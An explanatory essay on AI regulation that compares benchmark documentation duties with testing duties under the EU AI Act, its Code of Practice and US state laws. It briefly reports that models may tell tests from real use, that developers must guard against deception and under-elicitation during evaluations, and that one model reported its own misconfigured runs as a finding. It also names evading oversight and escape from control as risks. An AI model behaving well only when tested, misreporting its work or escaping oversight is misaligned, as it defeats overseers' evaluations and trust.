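# Should AI regulation require tests of specific uses and capabilities, or only documentation of benchmarks?

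## Documentation duties, benchmarks and testing duties

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models usually evaluate them before release, systematically assessing how well they perform and what harm they could cause. AI regulation increasingly covers these evaluations. Many rules impose a documentation duty, a legal duty to record or disclose information about a model, including evaluation results the developer already has. Fewer impose a testing duty, a legal duty to carry out a specified kind of test, whatever the result. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes both. People disagree about whether documentation is enough or whether lawmakers should require tests of particular uses, such as medical advice, and of dangerous abilities, such as mounting cyberattacks.

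Most of this disagreement concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The maker of a program that identifies plants knows what to test it on, but nobody can list in advance everything people will use a general-purpose model for, since the same model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about a rash. This problem is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws usually identify by the amount of computation used to train them.

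### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a well-known one, MedQA, built from medical licensing exam questions. One question describes a 27-year-old man with diabetes who has had pain on urinating for three days and had unprotected sex on a recent trip. His urine contains signs of white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The options for the most likely cause are lupus and the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis. The answer key gives the chlamydia bacterium.

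A program puts each question to the model and awards one point if the model picks the option in the answer key. The American part of MedQA has 1,273 test questions, so a model that answers 1,146 correctly scores 90 per cent. Guessing at random among four options would score about 25 per cent.

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) compiled 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. They had the model assign a probability to each of the four answer letters and counted the most likely letter as its answer. The score therefore doesn't reflect how uncertain the model was. In one question that *MedJev* (2026) reproduces, about the physical features of a boy with a genetic disorder, the model gave the right option a probability of 0.41 and a wrong one 0.26, and it earned the same full point as it would have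 with 0.99 on the right option.

In 2020 the best method that Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7 per cent of the American questions right. Scores have since risen considerably, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests across a range of professional and scientific subjects.

The validity of a test result is how far it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, and external validity is how far the result holds outside the test. A MedQA score of 90 per cent is strong evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but much weaker evidence that it can safely advise a frightened person at home. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends benchmarks to organisations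 short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

### Models, systems and one example

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product that someone builds on it, with its instructions, tools, interface and users. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests, or software that lets the model plan and act over many steps. Two companies can therefore use the same model in products that behave quite differently.

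Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model with excellent published benchmark scores, including on medical exam questions. Another company builds the model into a symptom-checking app. Users enter their symptoms, and the app advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. The developer also sells direct access to the model, so anyone with an account can ask it for help attacking a computer network.

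Both dangers come from the same model with the same scores, but a low score has different implications for each. The app does harm when the model performs badly, for instance when it tells someone having a heart attack to go to bed, so a low score is a reason for concern. The network attacker does harm when the model performs well, so a low score is reassuring, provided that the testers really tried to get a high one.

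The two dangers call for different tests. A use-case test checks a system for one stated use, with the people, conditions and consequences of error specific to that use. Here it would check how the finished app performs for people who are unwell and mostly not doctors, and it would count a missed emergency as a worse error than an unnecessary trip to the clinic. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can substantially help a person do it. Here it would check whether the model can break into a defended network, or can help a person of modest skill get much further than they would alone.

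Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best possible performance. A human uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. An independent evaluator is a tester who is neither the developer nor under the developer's control.

### Where model documentation came from

The model card, the usual form of AI documentation, is older than the general-purpose models it now accompanies. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), posted online that October and presented at a conference the following January, proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, including the model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it, and results broken down by group. Mitchell and colleagues were worried about models that failed some groups of people without any warning to the buyer. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student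 at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and such products came with very little information about their performance.

The sample card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. It lists sorting out smiling pictures as a suitable use and detecting emotion as an unsuitable one. It also gives error rates by age and gender. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more often than for other groups. Documentation works well here because the program has one job, so the developers could state the use, test for something close to it, and print both on the same page.

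Because a general-purpose model has no single use, its tests are less closely tied to a stated use. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Some companies now also publish system cards, which cover the product as well as the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces that idea to Meta, which reasoned that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone. In the symptom-checker example, the developer's model card could not describe the app because another company wrote it later.

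Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced model cards, wanted them used alongside outside audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), not as a substitute for testing. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

### Five degrees of duty

"Documentation or testing" sounds like a choice between two things. A legislature in fact has at least five degrees of duty to choose from:

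1. Publish the scores. The developer must disclose the evaluation results it has.
2. Describe the methods. The developer must also explain how it got those results: which version of the model it tested, on which questions, with which settings and instructions.
3. Carry out specified tests. The developer, or the company that builds the product, must run a named kind of test even if it would not otherwise have done so.
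4. Let an outsider test. The company must give an independent evaluator enough access to run tests of its own.
5. Meet a set level. Nobody may release or use the model or system unless its test result reaches that level. This is a pass requirement.

Publishing scores and describing methods are documentation duties. Specified tests and outside tests are testing duties, and a pass requirement attaches a consequence to a test. Much confusion in the debate comes from treating these duties as one. Someone can favour compulsory tests but oppose pass requirements, on the grounds that nobody yet knows where to set the level. Someone else can want outside testers inside every frontier developer but accept confidential results. A legislature could also set different duties for different uses and capabilities. It could require the symptom-checker to pass a test and require only an outside test of a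 model's ability to attack networks, or the reverse.

Existing law tends to sit low on this scale or between its steps. The EU AI Act's duty to "perform model evaluation", which covers only the most capable general-purpose models, is a testing duty in form, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that the Act gives little guidance on what the evaluation should contain. The documentation duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), while lawmakers have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027–2028. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Only four binding provisions required anyone to carry out an evaluation, and only two of those applied to the model's developer. Across the sample, the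 company under evaluation was usually also the evaluator.

### What a regulator would learn about each danger

If developers only had to publish benchmark scores, the regulator would see the model's high score on medical examination questions and could reasonably conclude that the model has considerable medical knowledge. The regulator would learn nothing about the app, which did not exist when the developer ran the benchmark. It might also find no score for network attacks. If the duty covers every result, a missing score means that the developer ran no such test, so a developer can avoid publishing a worrying result by not testing. If the developer may choose what to publish, a missing score could also mean that it ran the test and withheld the result.

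The regulator would also struggle to check the scores it did have. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases.

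A duty to describe methods would help with that. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings or the wording of the prompt. They also traced a score of 0.994 for GPT-5, misleadingly labelled as a result on the mathematics benchmark MATH, to the advanced-mathematics portion of a smaller version called MATH-500. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies relying on benchmarks for legal compliance also disclose how hard the questions are, when they were last updated, and whether anyone has checked for leaks into the training data.

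From such a description, the regulator would learn that the medical score came from multiple-choice questions and that no patient took part. It could also see how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's ability to attack networks. A model that refuses to answer scores low on a hacking test, but that score doesn't show that the model would fail if it tried. A description of methods therefore exposes gaps in the evidence but does not fill them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls transparency a weak instrument of governance and a precondition for stronger ones, and both claims seem right.

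Requiring specific tests gives the regulator evidence that might otherwise not exist, such as how often people who consult the app end up with the right advice, or whether the model can get into a defended network. If the law requires only that developers "evaluate the model", a developer might comply by running another public benchmark, which would not provide that evidence. The law also has to put the duty on the right company, since the model's developer may never have heard of the app. Whoever runs the test has an interest in the result. The app company would benefit from easy cases, and the developer would benefit if testers gave up early on the network.

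An outside test deals with that interest. The regulator would learn whether someone else can reproduce the company's results, and whether a more determined tester can get more out of the model. But the evaluator's access has to match the danger being tested. An evaluator who can reach only the bare model learns little about the symptom-checker, because patients will use the model through the app's instructions and interface. To test for network attacks, the evaluator may need the bare model, with its refusals switched off if possible. Such arrangements already have some legal basis in the EU, where rules on access to models and on the appointment of independent experts took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

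A pass requirement would give the regulator a rule for acting on test results, but no new facts about either danger. Somebody would have to set the passing level beforehand, and that level would work differently in each case. The symptom-checker would have to catch at least a certain share of emergencies, and the regulator would have to decide whether to compare it with a doctor, a telephone advice line or a person searching the web alone. For network attacks, the level would limit how well the model could perform the task, so the developer would pass if the model performed poorly enough.

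## What current law requires developers to document and to test

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, unless they release them free under an open licence. Developers of the most powerful of these models must also evaluate them for large-scale dangers. A company that sells a system for a use the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, will have to test the system for that use, but not before December 2027. California and New York instead require the largest developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them.

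### Documentation of every general-purpose model

Article 53, in the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires developers to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model", including "the results of its evaluation". Developers must give this file to a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, on request. The only document that Article 53 requires them to publish is a summary of the content used for training, so developers decide whether the public sees the evaluation results.

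The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the file must contain at a minimum. Its first section, which applies to all general-purpose models, covers the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, size, licence, the data and computation used to train it, and its known or estimated energy consumption. Evaluation results appear only in the second section, which applies to the most powerful models. Since the article itself mentions results, the most likely reading is that the developer of an ordinary model must record any results it has but need not produce new ones. Even the listed items are required only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

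The developer must also give companies that build on its model, such as the maker of the symptom-checking app, enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. But the European Union's minimum list, in Annex XII, mostly covers practical matters such as formats, licence, software versions, and where the training and test data came from. The app's maker could receive everything on the list without learning how the model did on any medical question. The maker could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without some test results, and a regulator might agree, but the list doesn't settle the question.

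Neither duty applies to a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. This exemption does not cover models powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules.

The Commission offers a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter covers Annex XII and the first section of Annex XI (European Commission, 2025). It includes a Model Documentation Form, which a developer can complete without testing anything.

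### Evaluation of the most powerful models

The Act calls the most powerful models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

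Benchmarks already have a legal role in classifying models, because Article 51 provides for classification by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". When the Commission designates a model itself, its criteria include benchmark results, the model's size and its number of users. A developer whose model crosses the computation threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

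Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model using standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which the developer also has to document. A developer that ran no tests would break this rule even if its documentation were complete.

Article 55 is much less definite about which tests developers must run. It doesn't mention cyberattacks, weapons or any other particular danger, and it sets no score that a model must reach or stay below. Annex XI requires developers of these models to describe their evaluation strategies and results "on the basis of available public evaluation protocols and tools", or of other methods. Public benchmarks seem to qualify. The annex also refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing", so the Act itself doesn't require developers to use outside testers. Article 55 falls at the third of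 the five degrees of duty, carrying out specified tests, although it leaves those tests largely unspecified.

### The legal weight of the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the Code supplies most of that specification. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Article 55 allows developers to rely on such a code until Europe has a harmonised standard, a technical standard that gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

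Following a code of practice does not create a presumption of compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes codes as having "limited legal effect". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, which under the original text would have given the code general validity across the EU.

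The Code matters more in practice than this suggests. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", without an agreed text to rely on.

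### What signatories have to test

Under the Code, signatories must examine four risks for every model in the systemic-risk group: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks, using a longer list that includes major accidents and harm to democratic processes. This European text does require dangerous-capability tests by name, but only from companies that have agreed to it.

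The main duty is in Measure 3.2, which requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what effects it has. The methods must suit the model and the risk, and some of the testing must be open-ended so that testers can discover unexpected abilities. Examples in the measure include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing), simulations and human uplift studies.

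These are only examples, so the Code doesn't require anyone to run a human uplift study. A signatory that relied on question-and-answer benchmarks for cyberattacks would have to defend them as state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, "beyond best practice". The standard therefore rises as research advances, without an amendment. It also leaves much open to dispute, because researchers at the forefront seldom agree on one evaluation method.

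During development, signatories to the Code run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which don't have to meet the full standard and can be fully automated. They run these at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. They must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market.

Appendix 3 contains the quality rules for the full evaluations. The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", and its glossary divides this into three properties:

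- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the setting of the test. Evidence for it includes large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and precautions against test questions leaking into the training data.
- External validity has the same meaning as before. A company might support it by documenting how the test environment "diverges from the real-world context".
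- Reproducibility means that someone else can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Given the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found in published benchmark results, the Code is well ahead of ordinary practice here.

The appendix also regulates elicitation, which matters most for dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. Their effort must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. For example, if a criminal group could give a model hacking tools, let it run for days, and retrain it to stop refusing, a developer that gave the model one attempt with no tools would be simulating a weaker adversary than the real one. The Institute's examples of proper elicitation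 include more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

### What signatories have to report

Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires it to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The word "all" stops a company from passing on only the results it likes. For each evaluation the company must also explain:

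- how it ran the test and what the tasks were
- how it scored the answers
- how it tried to draw out the model's best performance
- how the scores compare with those of people, where such a comparison exists, and across versions of the model

The company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office requests them. Random samples let an official check whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability. If a model scored low on network attacks because it kept refusing, a few transcripts might well show this. The report must also compare the model's risk with its safeguards in place to its risk when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. These could be very different for a model that refuses to help hackers.

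These are strong versions of the second degree, describing the methods. The public gets only a summary, which signatories publish only if and "insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Smaller companies may give less detail even to the AI Office.

With some exceptions, a company must update the report at least every six months while one of its most capable models is on the market. It must also update the report when something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, including new findings that weaken the external validity of its earlier tests.

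The Code also comes close to requiring models to pass a test. Each signatory must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must then apply a safety margin that allows for, among other things, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. However, the signatory itself sets the tiers and decides where the model falls. The main check on lenient tiers is its duty to justify both decisions to the AI Office.

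### Outside evaluators and their exemptions

Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to assess the model. Under the Code, evaluators are independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that signatories must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version would suit the network-attack test.

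A signatory needs no outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as safe, or if it made reasonable efforts and could not find a qualified evaluator. It must justify either exemption in the Model Report. The second exemption is understandable while few organisations can do this work, but it gives a company little reason to help increase their number.

After release, signatories must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' test material without permission, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct. They can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. These protections matter because an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access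 has a reason to be lenient. The "similarly safe" exemption also applies here.

### How light benchmarks can exempt a model

Because so much depends on that exemption, its conditions in Appendix 2.2 deserve a closer look. A signatory compares its new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each risk. A model could therefore qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The new model has to meet three conditions:

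1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
2. The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The company knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

Suppose the reference model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer wants to release a smaller, cheaper model that solves 38. The smaller model meets the benchmark condition and qualifies if it also meets the other two. A full outside assessment would take up scarce testers' time on a model that probably adds no danger. A new flagship model that solves 60 tasks would not qualify.

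The benchmark condition is weakest when a test has become too easy. If the reference model and the new one both solve 97 tasks out of 100, their scores are equal, yet the new model may be far better at harder attacks that the benchmark does not include. The Code guards against this in part by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. It also permits signatories to disregard minor increases in capability that add no material risk, which leaves the company that benefits from the exemption to judge which increases qualify.

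A model can serve as a reference model if it went through the full assessment and the AI Office received its report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve, provided that the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore skip outside testing of a new model because it scores no higher than an older one that no outsider ever tested. The effect is probably limited for now, because capabilities have risen so quickly since mid-2025 that a leading model will probably score higher than one from before that date. The exemption should mostly help smaller models.

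A successful claim removes the need for outside evaluators before and after release, and for a public summary of the Model Report. If the claim covers every identified risk, it also ends the six-monthly updates. The signatory must still do its own assessment of the model and report to the AI Office, including on why the exemption applies. A benchmark score can therefore help determine how much scrutiny a model gets, but under the Code a company can't rely on the score alone.

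### Tests of high-risk systems for their intended purpose

Article 9 comes closest to requiring tests of specific uses under the Act. It applies to high-risk systems, which are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and systems that form part of certain products already under EU safety law, listed in Annex I. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. In the symptom-checker example, the app company would have to run the test, and the developer of the underlying model would not.

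Article 9 is worded more specifically than Article 55. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing "shall ensure that high-risk AI systems perform consistently for their intended purpose". Providers must test the system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose".

For the symptom-checker, a suitable metric might be the share of real emergencies in which the app tells the user to go to hospital. A probabilistic threshold might be a share of at least 95 per cent, with a stated degree of statistical confidence. The company has to set both before testing, so it can't lower the threshold to 85 per cent after the app scores 88.

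Article 9 lets the provider choose the metrics and thresholds. They must be "appropriate", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act gives no figure for any use. Providers must therefore test their systems and meet thresholds they set themselves, much as the Code requires for dangerous capabilities. Technical standards could narrow that freedom, but they have come late.

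The provider also does not have to involve real users. Under Article 9, testing "may include" trials in real-world conditions. Anyone who runs such a trial under the Act needs the national authority to approve the plan, and in most countries the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The trial can last six months, with one extension of another six. The 2026 amendments extended this option from the listed uses to products under EU safety law. A provider could avoid these requirements by testing on stored cases, but the regulator might then never learn how frightened people describe their symptoms to the app.

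### The postponement of the high-risk rules

None of these requirements applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. Regulation 2026/1744 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the symptom-checker counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, the later date applies to it. EU lawmakers justified the delay by saying that standards and guidance were late and that national authorities were being appointed slowly, which they expected to raise the cost of compliance considerably.

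The Regulation also confirms that a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without running the Article 9 tests, provided it does not change the design significantly. AI products change often, so many will lose this exemption before long, but how many will depend on what authorities count as a significant change. Systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

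Two other amendments affect who must test under the Act. The Commission can now limit certain duties, including those in Article 9, where product-safety law already gives at least equal protection. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules. These changes are meant to avoid duplicate tests without lowering protection. Whether they succeed depends on legal texts that the Commission must put in place by August 2027, or by August 2028 for machinery.

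### Frontier laws in American states

Congress has not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

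These large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses third parties to assess both. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control.

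When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test. A developer could comply by describing a weak method in its framework, following it, and accurately reporting the result. It could also report that no outside evaluator took part. Among the five degrees of duty, the law belongs with publishing scores and describing methods, though it requires summaries rather than full results.

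SB 53 also makes once-voluntary promises enforceable by requiring a company to comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework promises a human uplift study before release, skipping the study breaks the law, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The drawback is that lawyers may advise companies to promise less, since developers with the most thorough frameworks take on the greatest legal exposure.

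New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a kind of pass requirement without a set test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees them. Like SB 53, the Act requires developers to describe their testing but lets them choose the tests.

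### Colorado and consequential decisions

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, regulated AI by use instead of by capability. It covered systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care, and it focused on discrimination.

As passed in 2024, the law required developers to tell customers how they had evaluated a system for performance and discrimination before offering it. Companies that used such a system had to complete impact assessments, which included the metrics they used to judge its performance and its known limitations. They also had to check at least once a year that it was not causing discrimination. That annual check was the closest the law came to requiring tests, but the law did not specify what a company had to measure or how large a disparity was too large. A published benchmark would have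 been of little help with this check, since discrimination depends on the particular applicants and decision.

Colorado's legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 and has since revised it. The assessments in the 2024 version show how a state can attach duties to a particular use of AI, but they may not match what companies in Colorado must do now.

The table places these duties on the five degrees described earlier.

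| Law or code | Who must act | Main duty | Degree of duty | Does it compel a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open-source models | Keep technical documentation and give it to authorities on request | Scores and methods, for authorities and not the public | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model and carry out adversarial testing | Specified tests, in general terms | Yes, but the developer chooses which |
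| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign it | Test for four named risks, report all relevant results, admit outside evaluators unless exempt | Methods, specified tests and outside tests, plus a release limit that the company sets | Yes, for signatories |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Test for the intended purpose against thresholds fixed in advance | Specified tests, plus a pass level that the provider sets | Yes |
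| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments | Scores and methods, in summary | Only tests that the developer's framework promises |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | Scores and methods, in summary | Only tests that the developer's framework promises |
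| Colorado, SB 24-205 as passed in 2024 | Developers and users of systems for consequential decisions | Describe evaluations, assess impact, check yearly for discrimination | Mainly methods | A yearly check, with no set method |

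## What a benchmark score shows and what it leaves out

Most duties in current law leave developers some freedom to choose their evidence, and a benchmark score is usually the cheapest evidence to produce. Suppose a regulator receives a medical exam score for the model behind the symptom-checker, and the developer tested the right version, kept every result and counted correctly. The regulator could still draw the wrong conclusion from the score in several ways.

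### From a score to a conclusion

The validity of a test result depends on what someone concludes from it, and a MedQA score directly supports only conclusions about similar exam questions. It can estimate performance on those questions quite precisely. If a model gets 90 per cent on the 1,273 American questions, and they are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,273), or about 0.8 percentage points, so the model would very probably score between 88 and 92 per cent on similar questions. With ten thousand more exam questions, the regulator could narrow that range but would learn nothing more about the app.

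*The Benchmark Ceiling* expresses the difference between these two kinds of error in an equation for a model's score:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

q is the quality that the public cares about, ε is random noise, and B measures how well the questions separate today's models. The bias ξ is a predictable gap between score and quality, which might arise because the model saw the questions in training. A better set of questions raises B and shrinks the noise, but it doesn't reduce any bias that remains.

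Car safety regulators can use one test to draw conclusions about many situations. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers know which physical quantities matter. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so nobody can say with confidence how far a good result on one set of requests applies to others.

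To see how far benchmarks are from real work, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own office. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Few benchmarks would catch that mistake, because their makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the next generation of models in November, and again none met the standard.

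The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also found that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would undermine more elaborate evaluations too.

### Risks that no question covers

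A score can't reveal a danger that the benchmark doesn't test for. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often benchmarks leave such gaps under the EU's Code of Practice, which lists capabilities and tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk. They read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five of the benchmarks the companies used. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions across six benchmarks.

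The researchers used a language model to sort every question into 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies. To choose the model, they compared the labels of three candidates with experts' labels on 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

The table gives some of the results. The right-hand column gives the share of relevant questions in each category, averaged over the six benchmarks. One question can fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

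| Capability or tendency | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
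| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

This result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues found 23 benchmarks in the companies' documents and set aside those on coding and mathematics because they saw little direct connection with safety. Their final six also left out a biosecurity test listed as SecureBio, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software, although OpenAI and Anthropic used both. Including SecureBio would almost certainly have raised the count for weapons above 17. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that the study also didn't cover the confidential tests that outside groups run for developers. The study is therefore good evidence that the best-known general benchmarks barely cover the most serious risks, but weak evidence about how much testing developers do.

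The study's large question counts also call for caution. It counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, the benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, which has only about 14,000 test questions. The most likely explanation is that the researchers included the much larger set of practice questions distributed with it. The discrepancy affects the raw counts more than the averages, because MMLU is only one of the six benchmarks averaged.

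The sorter also classed a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question as a hallucination, so 88,648 MMLU questions counted as hallucination tests. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. TruthfulQA, the only one of the six benchmarks designed to draw out false statements, contributed 738 questions.

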